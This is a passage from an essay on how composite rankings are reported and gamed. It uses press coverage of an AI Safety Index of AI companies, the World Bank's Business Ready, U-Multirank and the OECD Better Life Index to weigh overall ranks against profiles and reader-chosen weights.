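Axios reported the top three companies' overall grades, the three failing grades and the changes in rank. It named Existential Safety as the weakest domain but gave no company's grade for it. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP story, gave the companies' rankings and Anthropic's overall grade. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* added one domain score, OpenAI's 2.54 for Risk Assessment. eWeek gave all nine grades for Existential Safety and two of Anthropic's other domain grades.

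News reports can misstate even a simple ranking. AFP put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of the institute's table, and contradicted itself in the same article by placing DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Four articles are too few to measure press coverage in general. A domain grade can also make the news if it is striking enough. Kulp's December 2025 headline, for example, was about the low grades for existential safety, though it called the whole publication "an existential safety index" when existential safety was only one of its domains.

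Mistral, which placed last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. That is a fair question about what the index should cover, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher. Mistral didn't ask for more attention to its domain grades, and a profile would do little for it because it failed five of the six domains.

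### Two attempts to avoid an overall rank

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, whose first edition, published in October 2024, covered 50 economies. It scores each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, including taxation, labour and market competition. It also scores each economy on three pillars: the regulatory framework, public services, and operational efficiency (how easily firms can deal with the rules and services in practice). The Bank doesn't publish an overall score or rank.

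The absence of an overall ranking removes the figure most worth manipulating, but countries can still advertise their rank on each pillar. Hungary led the first edition on the regulatory framework, Estonia on public services and Singapore on operational efficiency. Rwanda came third on operational efficiency and lower on the other two pillars, so a government in its position could publicize only that third place. Anyone who wants an overall ranking can average the three pillar scores, although the equal weights would be the reader's choice and not the Bank's.

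U-Multirank, a university comparison partly funded by the European Commission, started in 2014 with more than 850 institutions. It graded them from A to E on indicators of teaching, research, knowledge transfer, international orientation and regional engagement, but gave no composite score. Users chose which indicators to compare and could limit the comparison to similar universities.

U-Multirank's own publicity soon brought back something like an overall ranking. The announcement of the first edition said that more than 95% of the universities had at least one A and only about 12% had more than ten. Counting As is a crude composite index, in which every indicator has the same weight and a B is worth no more than an E. U-Multirank later published lists of the top 25 universities on individual indicators and ready-made rankings on particular themes, so readers didn't have to build rankings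 themselves.

U-Multirank published its last regular edition in 2022, while the conventional league tables continued. It was a newcomer competing with established brands, and some leading research universities had opposed it from the start, so this outcome doesn't show that universities or students need a single rank.

### The costs of a profile

A profile gives companies more results to quote selectively. The transparency index reports scores for 15 major areas, and seven of the 13 companies have the best or joint-best score in at least one. OpenAI ranks seventh overall, but it is joint first in two areas that cover safeguards. It scores zero in four others, including computing power and the properties of its training data. An advertisement that mentioned only the two first places would be accurate but misleading.

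A buyer who has read all 195 of these scores may still not know which company to choose. Setting minimum scores may leave several companies to choose from, or none.

One answer is to let readers set the weights. Suppose a buyer cares only about what developers disclose about their models' risks and built-in safeguards, and weights the two equally. OpenAI and Anthropic would then each score 70%, Amazon 50% and Google 30%, although Google is six points ahead of OpenAI in the overall index. The buyer gets a clear ranking that suits the decision, and a colleague who disagrees can change the weights.

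The OECD has offered this kind of choice since 2011 in its Better Life Index, where visitors decide how much each of 11 topics counts in a comparison of countries. The method has its own problems. Readers in a hurry may keep the default weights, journalists will probably report the default order, and companies can look for weights that put them first. Readers also can't give weight to anything the publisher hasn't measured.

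Publishers can reduce these problems by asking readers to choose weights before they see any names, and by displaying the weights on every shared ranking. For readers who never open the tool, a publisher could print the lowest domain grade beside the overall one. Anthropic's result would then read "C+ overall, lowest grade D+ for Existential Safety", which takes up little more space than the C+ alone and is just as easy for a journalist to copy.
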